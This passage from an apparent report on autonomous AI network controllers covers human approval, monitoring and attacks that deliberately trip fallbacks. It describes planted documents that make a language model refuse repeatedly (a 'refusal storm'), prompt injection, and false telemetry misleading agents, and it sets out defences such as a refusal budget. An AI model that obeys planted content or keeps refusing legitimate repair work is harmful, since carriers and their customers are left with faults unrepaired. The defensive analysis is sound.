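Pre-authorisation depends on someone classifying actions correctly before a fault occurs. Hossain and Aljoby (2026), in *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks*, recommend human approval for high-impact changes but leave open how to rank actions by risk under uncertainty. The score above doesn't settle this either, because it depends on weights and a limit that nobody has tested on live networks.

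Actions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Wu warns that several agents can each follow a reasonable plan and still leave the network in a catastrophic state. A reversible action can also do permanent harm. If a controller wrongly switches off a busy link and restores it five minutes later, customers may still have lost five minutes of data.

### Should the controller act first while people monitor it?

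*Autonomous network operations* (Johnston, Niemöller and colleagues, 2026) presents the equipment maker Ericsson's position, which favors high autonomy. Under this approach, operators set the desired results and the limits, and the system plans, carries out and checks the changes. Safeguards include trying a change on a small part of the network first and rolling it back automatically if it fails. People monitor risk indicators and confidence scores and can override the system.

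In Fierce Network's *T-Mobile CTO*, John Saw, T-Mobile's chief technology officer, says that bringing human engineers into the loop during a disaster is "going to take a while", while AI can reorganise the network much faster. If an operator needed one minute to confirm each of the roughly 30,000 antenna changes reported for Winter Storm Fern, the reviews would take 500 hours. With bounded autonomy, an operator could instead approve the whole class of adjustments in advance and set limits on each one.

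Monitoring can shorten the harm from a wrong action but can't prevent it. Monitoring may be enough for an antenna adjustment that weakens coverage for two minutes, but it is a poor safeguard for a change that cuts off the operators' own access, because they can then neither see the damage nor reverse it. The lack of demonstrated closed-loop systems in Bilal and colleagues' survey is also a reason against giving a controller authority over a whole network.

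Johnston and colleagues favour high autonomy, but they keep human approval for sensitive parts of the network and let operators pause the automation while investigating anomalies. The need for confirmation therefore depends mostly on the action. Operators can authorise backup paths and temporary traffic limits in advance and let many small radio adjustments run under monitoring, but changes to routing policy should still require confirmation.

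### When an attacker triggers the fallback deliberately

A controller that stops whenever its evidence looks doubtful lets attackers stop repairs. An attacker may only need to make the measurements contradict each other, or make the model appear uncertain, while a real fault continues, rather than make the controller take a harmful action. In the cost model, the attacker increases *T*, and each extra minute adds *c* to the total.

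Bilal and colleagues describe one version of this threat, called jamming, in which an attacker plants documents that make a language model repeatedly refuse requests when it retrieves them. The resulting "refusal storm" can slow or stop incident handling. False telemetry can also mislead an agent, although the usual concern is that the agent will make the wrong change.

Smith and Pai's security section covers forged AI responses and prompt injection, mainly as ways to cause harmful actions. Their safeguards would block many such actions, but several work by stopping repairs. Two critical alarms together suspend all repairs on a device, and an unreadable response from the model sends the case to a human. Minor faults could also use up the default limits of five repairs and 20 requests to the model an hour before a serious fault begins. These rules are reasonable for accidents, but an attacker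 who knows them can deliberately trigger them to stop the carrier's repairs.

An attacker can also target the queue of cases waiting for human review. In the earlier queueing example, one reviewer can handle ten cases an hour and nine already arrive. One extra false case an hour would make the queue grow without limit.

Several measures can reduce the damage:

- **Limit the hold to the affected area.** A contradiction about link A–B should stop changes that depend on that link, while repairs elsewhere continue. If one false report can freeze 1,000 links, the attack is cheap and its effect is large.
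- **Keep local protection independent.** Routers should still switch to their pre-authorised backup paths when the controller is on hold.
- **Check doubtful evidence against another source.** A test packet may resolve a false contradiction within seconds. Bilal and colleagues recommend such independent measurements.
- **Reserve capacity for serious faults.** Part of the hourly repair limit and part of the operators' time should be available only for urgent cases.
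- **Set a refusal budget.** This caps how often the system may refuse before it switches to a reduced but safe way of working, such as fixed rules without the language model.

If repeated refusals eventually caused the gate to let a change through, an attacker could use them to force an unsafe action. When the refusal budget runs out, the case should therefore go to a human or to a fixed set of pre-authorised actions, and the gate should stay closed to everything else.

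Carriers can test these measures by adding false evidence to simulated faults. Bilal and colleagues suggest measuring how often refusals halt the work and how long the system takes to give its first useful response. They found one study that directly tested telemetry manipulation against AI agents in IT operations. Much of the other security evidence comes from general-purpose agents, so it can't show how often such an attack would succeed against a network controller.
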